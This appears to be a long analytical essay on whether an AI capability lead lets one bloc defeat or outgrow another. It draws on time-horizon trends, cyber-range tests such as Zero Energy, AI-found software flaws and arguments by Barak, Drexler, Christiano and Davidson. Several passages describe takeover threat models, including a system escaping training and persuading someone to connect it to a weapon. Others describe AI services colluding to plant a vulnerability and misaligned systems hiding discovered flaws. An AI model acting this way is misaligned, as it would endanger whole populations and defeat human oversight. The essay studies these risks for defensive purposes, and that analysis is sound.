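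Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal research data. On that trend, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. This straight extrapolation assumes that limits on judgment and hardware won't slow the trend.

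### What a lead in months is worth

To see how much better A's system is than B's during a nine-month lead, it helps to convert months into performance.

METR does this with time horizons. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then gives the same tasks to AI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve to each AI's success rate, which usually falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. An AI with a horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert ten hours, although the AI may finish much sooner.

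On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If both blocs are on that trend, the gap between them is:

ratio of horizons = 2^(lead in months ÷ 3.6)

METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, which makes the same lead much less valuable:

| A's lead | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months |
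|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 32 |

If B's best system has a horizon of ten hours, A's best system would have a horizon of about 32 hours with a six-month lead and about 100 hours with a twelve-month lead.

The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and reward took up a sizable part of developers' compute. The compute used for this training can grow much faster than the total only while its share is small. The November figure implies tenfold growth a year, the rate the post had reported, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

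METR's estimates of task length are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies both blocs' horizons by the same factor does not change the ratio between them. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger experts on the harder tasks, which would be more worrying because it could also distort the trend.

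Horizons on real research may also be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. If Naam is right, the table overstates how much a lead helps with messy work.

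### Why task length is not power to attack

A system with ten times the time horizon is not ten times as dangerous. Most of METR's tasks have no opponent, whereas an attacker faces people who change passwords and disconnect machines. An attack may also need things that skill can't provide, such as a laboratory or an agent inside the target's office.

Reliability also matters, and how much it matters depends on whether B can detect failed attempts. If a break-in has five stages and A's system passes each one half the time, it gets through all five only about 3 percent of the time. If B notices the first failure and closes the gap, A has probably lost its chance. If B notices nothing and A can make 100 independent attempts, the same system, with the same horizon, will succeed at least once about 96 percent of the time.

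A longer time horizon does not help a system attack a program that has no flaws left, but it may let the system find the one flaw that everyone else has missed. The number of copies that A can run also matters, and time horizons do not measure it.

### How rivals catch up

A's lead grows if A improves faster than B. Suppose A starts nine months ahead and improves twice as fast as B because its better AI speeds up its research. Nine months later, A is 18 months ahead at B's pace, and the ratio of their horizons has grown from 5.7 to 32. But if B improves twice as fast as A because it can copy A, the lead disappears in nine months.

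Followers often do move faster, since they know something is possible and can skip the ideas that failed. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish its training method. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a comparable model and described its own method. If A's system never leaves its laboratories, B has no such example to follow. B might still find the same idea, but it would not know which of its many ideas was worth a large training run.

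Distillation is a more direct way to catch up. B sends a large number of questions to A's model and trains its own model on the answers, so that it learns some of the stronger model's abilities without having to discover them. B can distill only a model whose answers it can get, so if A sells a weaker model and keeps the best one for its own staff, B can distill only the weaker one. Secrecy therefore hinders distillation more than it hinders any other way of catching up.

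Developers also learn from each other's publications. Any developer could use the transformer, the design behind today's language models, after researchers at Google described it in 2017. A company that stops publishing slows everyone else down, but it also loses the improvements outsiders would have made to its methods. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions in METR's report shows that the company expects some of its unpublished information to help competitors.

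Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, even if their companies publish nothing. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. A secretive developer can limit this by dividing a project so that few people understand all of it. Automation may limit it further, because if AI does most of the research, fewer people may know the details well enough to repeat the work elsewhere. Researchers are also less likely to move between hostile blocs than between companies in the same city.

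Falling costs are the hardest for A to stop. Chips improve and known methods get more efficient, so B can eventually afford a system as good as A's current one. But A can spend the same savings on a stronger system. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that cheaper training spreads a given capability to more people while large developers, who spend the most, move on to the next one. If A's secret methods are also more efficient than B's, A's costs fall faster.

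A company that keeps its best system at home gives up income that would have paid for more chips, and it learns less about how the system fails in ordinary use. But it can do research with the chips it would otherwise need to serve that system to customers. A government that covered the company's costs could remove most of the financial pressure to release anything.

B may also fail to notice that the gap has widened. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included the models that Anthropic had not released.

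## Whether a much more capable system could defeat existing defenses

Suppose B's defenses have stopped every system A has had so far. A's new system might still get through them, whether A's government orders the attack or the system is misaligned and attacks on its own. B can't test its defenses against a system it has never seen, so its best evidence comes from cases where a new model faced a defense that had stopped an older one.

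### The single-domain claim

Otto and SammyDMartin argue that if winning in one domain is enough for a takeover, an attacker that wins there defeats the entire defense, even if the defender wins in every other domain. They call this the "single domain theorem".

Suppose B spends $100 billion on defense, $20 billion in each of five domains, with a balance of 3 in each. Beating B in all five would cost an attacker $300 billion, but beating it in one would cost only $60 billion, which A can afford. To be safe from an attacker that spends the same $100 billion in a single domain, B would need a balance above 5. At a balance of 3, peace between the blocs lasts only if neither thinks a single victory is worth $60 billion and whatever retaliation follows.

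The theorem is close to a tautology, because it assumes a domain where one victory is enough. Whether any such domain exists is a question of fact. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest hacking, manipulating people, long-term planning and inventing new technology as candidates, but say it is unclear how good a system would have to be at any of them. They find it plausible that making an extremely deadly pathogen would be enough. They also sketch a short route to power in which a system escapes training and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It then fires the weapon once and threatens to fire again unless people obey.

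Destroying a country is easier than taking it over. A pandemic might kill most of B's population, but a system that needs electricity would then have nobody to run the power stations, unless it already had robots or had kept some people on its side. It could use the disease as a threat instead, but it would then have to survive whatever people did to stop it. A biological attack may therefore be enough to cause a catastrophe but not a takeover, though the catastrophe would be about as bad for B's population.

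An intruder who controlled B's computer networks could steal money, read messages and cut off power, but people could still disconnect machines and restore them from backups. They would also keep any weapons that work without a network. Control of the networks becomes more dangerous when computers run the factories and the weapons. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test of this link by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case they went from a breach at the edge of a network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes, and they also moved physical equipment. Although the company ran the test in its own laboratory, the results suggest that B can't treat networks and infrastructure as separate.

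Layered defenses partly answer the claim, because an attacker may need only one domain but still has to complete every step within it. In the example of the stolen weapon, the attack fails if the defenders stop the escape, the person refuses to help, or the weapon needs a second person to fire it. Monitoring also helps. The computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that an attacker needs only one answer from an AI model whose sole protection is refusing dangerous requests, but has to avoid notice on every attempt if people are also looking for suspicious requests.

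Layered defenses reinforce each other only if they block the same route of attack. Strong passwords, for example, do nothing against an airborne virus. Otto and SammyDMartin recommend layered defenses but accept that a short enough route to takeover could defeat them. The single-domain claim is therefore most convincing for attacks that have few steps and leave little time to respond, a description that fits some biological attacks better than most computer attacks.

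### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has come closest to measuring how well a stronger system does against an unchanged defense. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and tells a model to break into them.

In April 2026, AISI tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. By the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

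The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The designers separated the company's office, management and research systems from one another. They also encrypted or signed the internal traffic, installed automatic protection on the machines and gave administrators a dedicated workstation. AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one.

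Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI gave it one goal, to gain administrative control over the research systems, and no further help. These were the results that AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and the accompanying technical report gave for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
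|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its ranges before.

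A setup mistake made the task easier by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They began roughly where an intruder who already had a foothold would, so the test measured their ability to move through a network more than their ability to get into one. AISI will test the two separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

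The network also had no security staff or defensive AI watching for intruders, only automatic protection. The median run took more than 15 hours, which might have given an alert team time to notice something and disconnect the research systems. Zorz lists other ways the test was easier than it could have been. AISI switched off the models' own safeguards, turned off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation, and used software without the updates issued since September. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

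Other limits may have held the models back. They had no internet access, and AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their results. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the scores as a minimum. It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

The important result for B is that the same network stopped every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol but none by GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released Sol in July, and AISI tested Astra about four months later, from November 10 to 13. B could have tested its defenses against Sol in July, found them sound, and learned almost nothing about how they would do in November.

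The people who built the network also overestimated its strength. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that they spent five months on it and, according to AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer. If experts with early access to unreleased models can misjudge their margin of safety this badly, B is very unlikely to choose the right margin when it can't see A's models at all.

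A successful run cost $168, while the defense took a team of specialists five months. The $168 covers using the model but not the enormous cost of training it. Once A has paid for the training, though, it can attack a thousand such networks for about $168,000.

Harder targets have held up better, and none of this shows that the same models could overpower a hardened country. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware and sorts the challenges by difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Some defenses still stop the strongest models that outsiders have tested, but a developer may have a stronger model that outsiders haven't tested.

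### One discovery, many defenses

Zero Energy was a single network, but an attacker can do more damage by finding a flaw in something that thousands of networks share. Two groups of such flaws became public in the last months of 2026. Researchers had found them or learned to exploit them with the help of AI.

The first case involved PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) recounts that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the firm Calif used AI to turn them into working attacks. The bugs were more than a decade old and had seemed harmless only because no one was yet skilled enough to use them.

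Calif alerted the organization that maintains PHP, which released emergency fixes on October 21. Website operators around the world took services offline while they installed the fixes. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that AI had also helped defenders test the repairs, though AI may make servers that are still unpatched easier to attack.

The defenders narrowly won this race. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026). But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the fixes came out. Whittaker concluded in late October that people had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. That is hard to judge afterward, because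 nothing happens whether a precaution worked or was unnecessary.

In the second case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected.

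Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, because the companies have named no affected method and will not publish how they found them. The official warnings are also hard to reconcile. On December 2, the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports.

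Shared flaws weaken the case for layers. Three independent layers that each stop 70 percent of attacks let through less than 3 percent. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the attacker knows one flaw that opens all three, perhaps because they rely on the same encryption. The share that gets through is then:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.3³ ≈ 12 percent

A fourth layer of the same kind would barely help, because most of the remaining danger comes from the shared flaw. B would do better to build one layer that works differently, such as a manual switch that no computer can operate.

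In both cases, people who wanted the flaws fixed found them first and told others. A government or a misaligned system that found the same weaknesses at home would have reason to keep them secret. B would then keep trusting encryption that A could break. The two companies found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that one developer may not be alone in knowing about such a weakness for long. But B's researchers would need models about as good as A's to find the weakness themselves.

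Software makers are already repairing flaws at record speed. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand weaknesses in its core in October alone. In September, experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had observed a marked rise in attacks that used AI. None of them exploited new weaknesses. So far, real attackers have mostly used AI against organizations that neglected basic security, so these attacks provide little evidence of how a well-defended bloc would fare.

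### Barak's argument from relative power

Barak, who teaches at Harvard and wrote *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* while working at OpenAI, thinks humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence. His example of a badly misaligned but well-armed actor is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. If it were sent back 200 years, it might rule the world, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. He concludes that the damage a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

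He applies this to AI by treating intelligence, roughly, as an amount of compute, which people can use for attack, defense or ordinary business. The world is fairly orderly now because it spends more on police, armies and other protection than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. Better AI multiplies what both sides can do with their resources. It may help attackers more, and defenders would then need a larger share, but Barak argues that the attackers' advantage can't be infinite. A large enough share of compute for defense should therefore keep the peace.

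Barak gives further reasons to think extinction would be hard to cause. The difficulty of an attack may grow faster than its size, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing them in many small ones. Attackers are also not always limited by a lack of intelligence. He thinks better planning by the attackers would have prevented many large attacks, including Pearl Harbor and September 11, because they would have seen that the attacks would not advance their aims.

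Barak also rejects Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that at some level of technology civilization faces devastation by default. He argues that if aligned superintelligent systems outweigh misaligned ones, they should discover each dangerous technology first and have time to prepare. Bostrom assumed that governments have a limited ability to take preventive measures, but Barak points to how quickly they imposed harsh restrictions during Covid.

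The argument holds only if many actors have superintelligence and the aligned systems are far ahead of the rest. In a reply to a reader, Barak compared this lead to that of the United States over North Korea, and contrasted it with the near balance of nuclear weapons between the United States and Russia. He also wants developers to always spend a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of their compute on safety. He concedes that if only one superintelligence existed and it wanted to destroy humanity, it would succeed.

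That concession matters for development at home because, if A's system is misaligned and far ahead of every other system, the world is temporarily close to the case in which Barak expects defeat. His reasoning is more reassuring if the lead is small or if many aligned systems of similar strength already exist. In the North Korean example, other countries did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons on its own soil. They have contained it because it stayed weak, but a system that speeds up its own development might not stay weak.

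Readers of the essay raised a different objection, that superintelligent systems might produce a century's worth of technology in about five years, including many new weapons, and defenders would have to be ready for each one. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping ten such weapons, defenders would need about a 99 percent chance of stopping each. Barak answered that the objection seemed to assume attackers had an infinite advantage. One reader replied that a finite advantage could be enough, and gave the example of an asteroid. Stopping one is possible in principle, but people in 1825 could not have done it with a few years' notice, however much they spent.

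The reader's argument is stronger than Barak's when time is short, because defenses can change slowly, as an example in Barak's own essay shows. Cryptographers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks followed in 2004, and many systems were still using MD5 in 2020. AI can shorten the research, but people still have to replace equipment, test the new version and persuade others to pay for it. The essay also notes that aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate about a hundredfold.

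A few technologies may allow no defense once someone has used them. The reader's extreme example is a physics experiment that destroys the universe, which people could prevent only by stopping everyone from trying it. Such an experiment may be impossible anyway, but to stop A from using any weapon like it, B would have to know what was happening in A's laboratories.

### Drexler's prepared world

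In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could develop as a large collection of services, each doing a limited job such as designing a vaccine or checking a program for errors. These services might surpass people at these jobs before anyone built a single superintelligent agent with long-term goals of its own. People could use them to strengthen their defenses before a superintelligent opponent existed. He thought a world that had prepared this thoroughly could live alongside a superintelligent agent that did not share its values.

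If B followed this plan, it might use one service to find flaws in its software, another to write the repairs and a third to check them. It could do the same for disease detection and the power grid. When A's dangerous system arrived, it would face defenses designed by superhuman tools, with no easy flaws left from the human era.

The plan depends on powerful services arriving well before powerful agents, and on people using the interval for defense. That interval now looks doubtful. Companies already sell general-purpose agents, and general-purpose models broke into Zero Energy, doing the research, planning the attack and building the tools themselves. Barak, who shares much of Drexler's optimism, doesn't expect a clear gap either. He thinks that by the time AI is superhuman at safety research, people will already be using it in places where it could do great harm.

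It also needs the services to stay honest with the people who use them. If the system that writes the repairs and the system that checks them colluded, they could leave a vulnerability for a third system to exploit. Drexler's 2022 essay *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* argues that developers can avoid this by using varied systems, giving them separate tasks and limiting how they communicate. The agents in the Hugging Face attack show that communication is hard to limit in practice, but nearly all were copies of one model, the arrangement Drexler warns against.

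One reader of Barak's essay also objects that people would have to approve many of the services' decisions. Waiting for approval would slow B down during an attack, as it would any closely supervised defender, but B could tolerate the delay while it was still preparing.

### Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

In his 2019 essay *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an assumption that would have to be true for people to keep most of their influence. It says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a strategy that works about as well. The name comes from game theory. In some board games, the second player can't have a sure way to win, because the first player could have used it first.

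If the assumption holds, a majority can keep its share. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and people control the other 99 percent. Divide the people into 99 groups with 1 percent each, and let every group copy the AI's strategy. All 100 parties are then in the same position, so each can expect the same final share:

expected share of each party = 1 ÷ 100

people's total = 99 × (1 ÷ 100) = 99 percent

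Christiano took this argument from an earlier piece by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. The AI's cleverness gains it nothing if everyone else can do what it does. If it builds robot factories, people build 99 times as many.

People can copy such a strategy only if they have AI that is about as capable and that obeys them. Christiano treats the difficulty of alignment as a main way the assumption could fail. If A's system is strong because A skipped slow safety work, B can match it only by skipping the same work. B may then face two misaligned systems instead of one.

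People also have to know what the strategy is and have time to use it. B can see a new factory by satellite, but it can't see a research method or a secret flaw in its encryption. A nine-month delay matters a great deal if the contest ends in a week, though it may not matter much in a contest over factories that lasts for decades.

The calculation also assumes a fixed amount of influence to share. People need food, air and a tolerable climate, while software on a protected computer doesn't. An AI could release a disease that kills people but leaves its own machines unharmed. No group of people could gain by copying this strategy, so they could only defend against it. Laws have a similar but smaller effect, because a lawful group can't copy a strategy that depends on stolen money and hacked servers.

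The 1 percent figure is also an assumption, and it fits a system that escapes with few resources. If a misaligned system first takes control of A, it has roughly half of the two blocs' resources, and by the same reasoning B can expect to keep only half. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest when people catch a misaligned system early, before it has acquired factories, chips and allies.

### What decides the outcome

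The three optimistic arguments depend on some of the same facts, and a rough formula can show how two of them combine. B holds a domain as long as:

m × (attacker's resources ÷ defender's resources) < balance

Here m is how much more A's system gets out of each dollar than B's. If the blocs spend equally in a domain with a balance of 3, B holds until A's system is three times as effective as B's. If B and its allies outspend A four to one, B holds until A's system is twelve times as effective. In a domain that favors attack, with a balance of 0.5, B would have to outspend A by more than two to one to hold, even if their systems were equally good.

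A longer capability lead raises m, but more resources for defense can offset this. In the formula, m grows smoothly, but the Zero Energy results suggest that it can jump. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the next model succeeded in every run it finished. Extra spending helps B little against a flaw that only A's system can find, unless the money goes to a defense that doesn't depend on the flawed part.

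Warning time is how long B has between learning of a danger and facing it. Suppose A has a nine-month lead, and B discovers after six months that A's system is dangerous. If B must be ready before it catches up, it has three months left. B could install a software patch in that time, as website operators did within days in October. Replacing its encryption would probably take longer. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have known about their findings for some time, expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, though they had planned to take several years. Improving ventilation in every school and office would take even longer.

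One reader of Barak's essay thought that even if AI went from the level of a brilliant human scientist to superintelligence in six months, that could be long enough to win a war against it. This depends on how early in those six months people notice the change.

B would gain most from having systems as good as A's. Some defenders get early access to the best models. OpenAI gives approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions and monitors how they use it. Defenders without such access can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder reported that the best of these trailed the leading closed models by about four months on cybersecurity overall and by about seven on The Last Ones. In 2025, AISI estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months. Even a few months can matter, since the model that failed on Zero Energy was only about four months older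 than the one that succeeded in every run.

Defenders may still be at a disadvantage even if their AI is as capable as the attackers'. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital that lets an agent rearrange its network could lose its patient records, so its staff will want to check each change first.

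The quickest way for B to get an equal system would be to obtain a copy of A's. But if A's model is misaligned, the copy is probably misaligned in the same way, and B would have put that copy in charge of its own defenses.

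## How a country could dominate without attacking anyone

A might also come to dominate B without testing B's defenses. If AI made A's economy grow faster than B's for long enough, A would end up producing nearly everything in the world, while B's networks and power stations kept working normally. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, describes this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He presents it as a route to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage that requires no aggression and breaks no international norms. He calls the argument speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

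### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. Davidson thinks AI able to do all human work, physical as well as mental, could change this, because a country could then turn its output into more labor. Robots would add to the workforce, the larger workforce would produce more, and the extra output could be used to build more robots, so growth would get faster as the economy got bigger.

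He illustrates this with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k measures how strongly output raises the growth rate. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose A starts with 60 units of output and B with 40, and k is 1/1200 per year for both:

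| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share of the total | A's yearly growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 5% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 10% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 50% |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 500% |

Country B stays exactly ten years behind Country A, reaching A's starting output in year 10 and following the same path from there. But A's first doubling takes ten years, its second takes five and its third takes two and a half, so the gap in output keeps growing even though the lag stays the same. B's own output nearly triples over the period, and its people may be richer than ever.

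The equation gives A infinite output in year 20, so it must break down before then. The outcome depends on how fast an economy can double before it reaches physical limits. Davidson calculates that a doubling time of about two years would be fast enough. At today's 3 percent growth, a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If output doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would be seven doublings, or a factor of 128. He finds it plausible that doubling could eventually take only weeks, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

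The example also assumes that the blocs don't trade, that neither copies the other's technology, and that k is the same for both. A modest difference in k would change the result. If B's k were 1/800, B would also start out growing at 5 percent a year, and A's share would stay at 60 percent. If B's k were higher still, B would overtake A. A country that is good at copying in effect has a higher k.

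### Trade and supply chains

When countries trade heavily, they grow more like one economy than like several. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if its countries had the same technology and traded with one another. Davidson therefore concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output, either alone or with its trading partners.

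He thinks a leader in AI could reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined. If that ratio also rose eightfold, the United States would produce about 70 percent of world output. By the same calculation, China would produce two thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a tiny share. A coalition is easier to imagine, because the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half.

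But no country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and on specialized steps in several other countries. If America cut itself off, it would have to rediscover much of what those suppliers know. Davidson replies that a leading country might accept the loss. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If its economy doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that protected its lead.

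This reply works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. If A lost two thirds of its output and B only one third, A would be left with 20 units and B with about 27, and B would be the faster-growing bloc. A country that makes something the leader can't replace therefore has some bargaining power. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht recommends that countries without frontier AI build up strengths of this kind, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory chips, or German and Japanese manufacturing skill. He warns that no such strength is permanent, and a leader with much better AI would have a strong reason to look for a substitute.

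### Copying

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that countries that are behind can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting technologies that already existed. Secrets are also hard to keep. Davidson thinks that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing time to answer. Anyone who buys a robot can also take it apart to learn how it works.

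The leader's own companies would spread its technology too, because AI workers are most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human labor. Most of those are abroad. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories. The robots would then be in Germany and could build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

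To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made the country richer, perhaps losing the revenue to Chinese competitors. It would also be shutting out other democracies, which many Americans would oppose. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block copying. He can imagine a small group making that effort after seizing power and putting obedient AI systems in charge of the government. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A Chinese-led bloc could attempt the same.

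The United States took some steps in this direction in 2026, though for other reasons. Leicht recounts that when Anthropic first gave selected customers access to its Mythos model in April, it included no foreign firms or governments. When the company wanted to expand the list, Washington intervened, citing security and a shortage of compute. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model in the world. The government later used export controls that temporarily cut off worldwide access to another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. So a government can withhold the best models for weeks or months, but to outgrow the rest of the world it would have to withhold them for years, along with most of the products they helped to design.

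Copying could also become too slow to help. Suppose B's engineers need a year to take apart one of A's new robots and build their own version. If A's robots double in performance every ten years, B's copy is only about 7 percent worse than A's newest model. If they double every two months, A's newest model is 64 times as good as the copy. B could use its own AI to copy faster. If that AI were only slightly behind A's, B would be able to keep up in most products, but if it were far behind, each copy could be obsolete before B finished it.

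The last objection Davidson considers is that the leader's potential partners might refuse to join a bloc that could later exclude them. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the world economy form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop everyone, because some would take the risk and others might find a way to use AI to make binding promises. He finds two other replies most persuasive. Members of an alliance with a shared ideology, such as democracy, may not expect any of them to find an equally strong reason to split off, and within a single country the government can prevent a breakaway.

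### Could one company do it?

A company would find it easier than a country to refuse every sale that helped its rivals. But even if it controlled all the best AI, it would also need more than half of the world's productive buildings and machines, and Davidson estimates that everyone else's are worth about $400 trillion. He supposes that the company has acquired $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a rival's AI catches up. By then it would have $512 trillion worth if its robots and factories could double their own number every month, but about $1.7 trillion if they took a year to double, which is his estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work.

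He originally bet against such fast doubling. He later wrote that the better starting point was the end of a burst of software self-improvement, when the company's AI would be much stronger, and that this made success more plausible. He still considers success unlikely. The company would also need its government not to intervene while it built an industrial base with obvious military uses.

### Resources nobody owns

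A leading country could also claim resources that lie outside anyone's defended territory. The largest is sunlight, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Davidson points out that a country that collected most of the rest could control more than 99.9 percent of the energy in use.

It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the resources in space, because other countries would see what was happening and might race to claim their own shares. But if the first country to arrive could take everything, a moderate lead would become an overwhelming one.

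Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose A has grown to 90 percent of world output because its technology is better. Technology can't improve forever, so A would eventually slow down and B would catch up. But if the two had divided the solar system while A was at 90 percent, A would keep 90 percent of the resources after losing its technological lead. Hardening wouldn't protect B from this, because A would be taking resources that B never owned.

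### RAND's simulations

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, which he thinks could decide the outcome. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organization RAND, presents a model that includes it. Sytsma uses the title phrase for a situation in which an early lead in AI reinforces itself and the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model follows a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in the hardware they have to run it on. In some runs it also tracks a gap in other capital, such as factories. Together these gaps determine the gap in income. Once any initial head start is over, the gap in quality changes like this:

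yearly change in quality gap = λ × quality gap + β × gap in use

If λ is negative, the follower catches up by copying. At −0.14, for example, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λ is positive, recursive self-improvement widens the gap. The number β measures how much a country learns from using AI widely.

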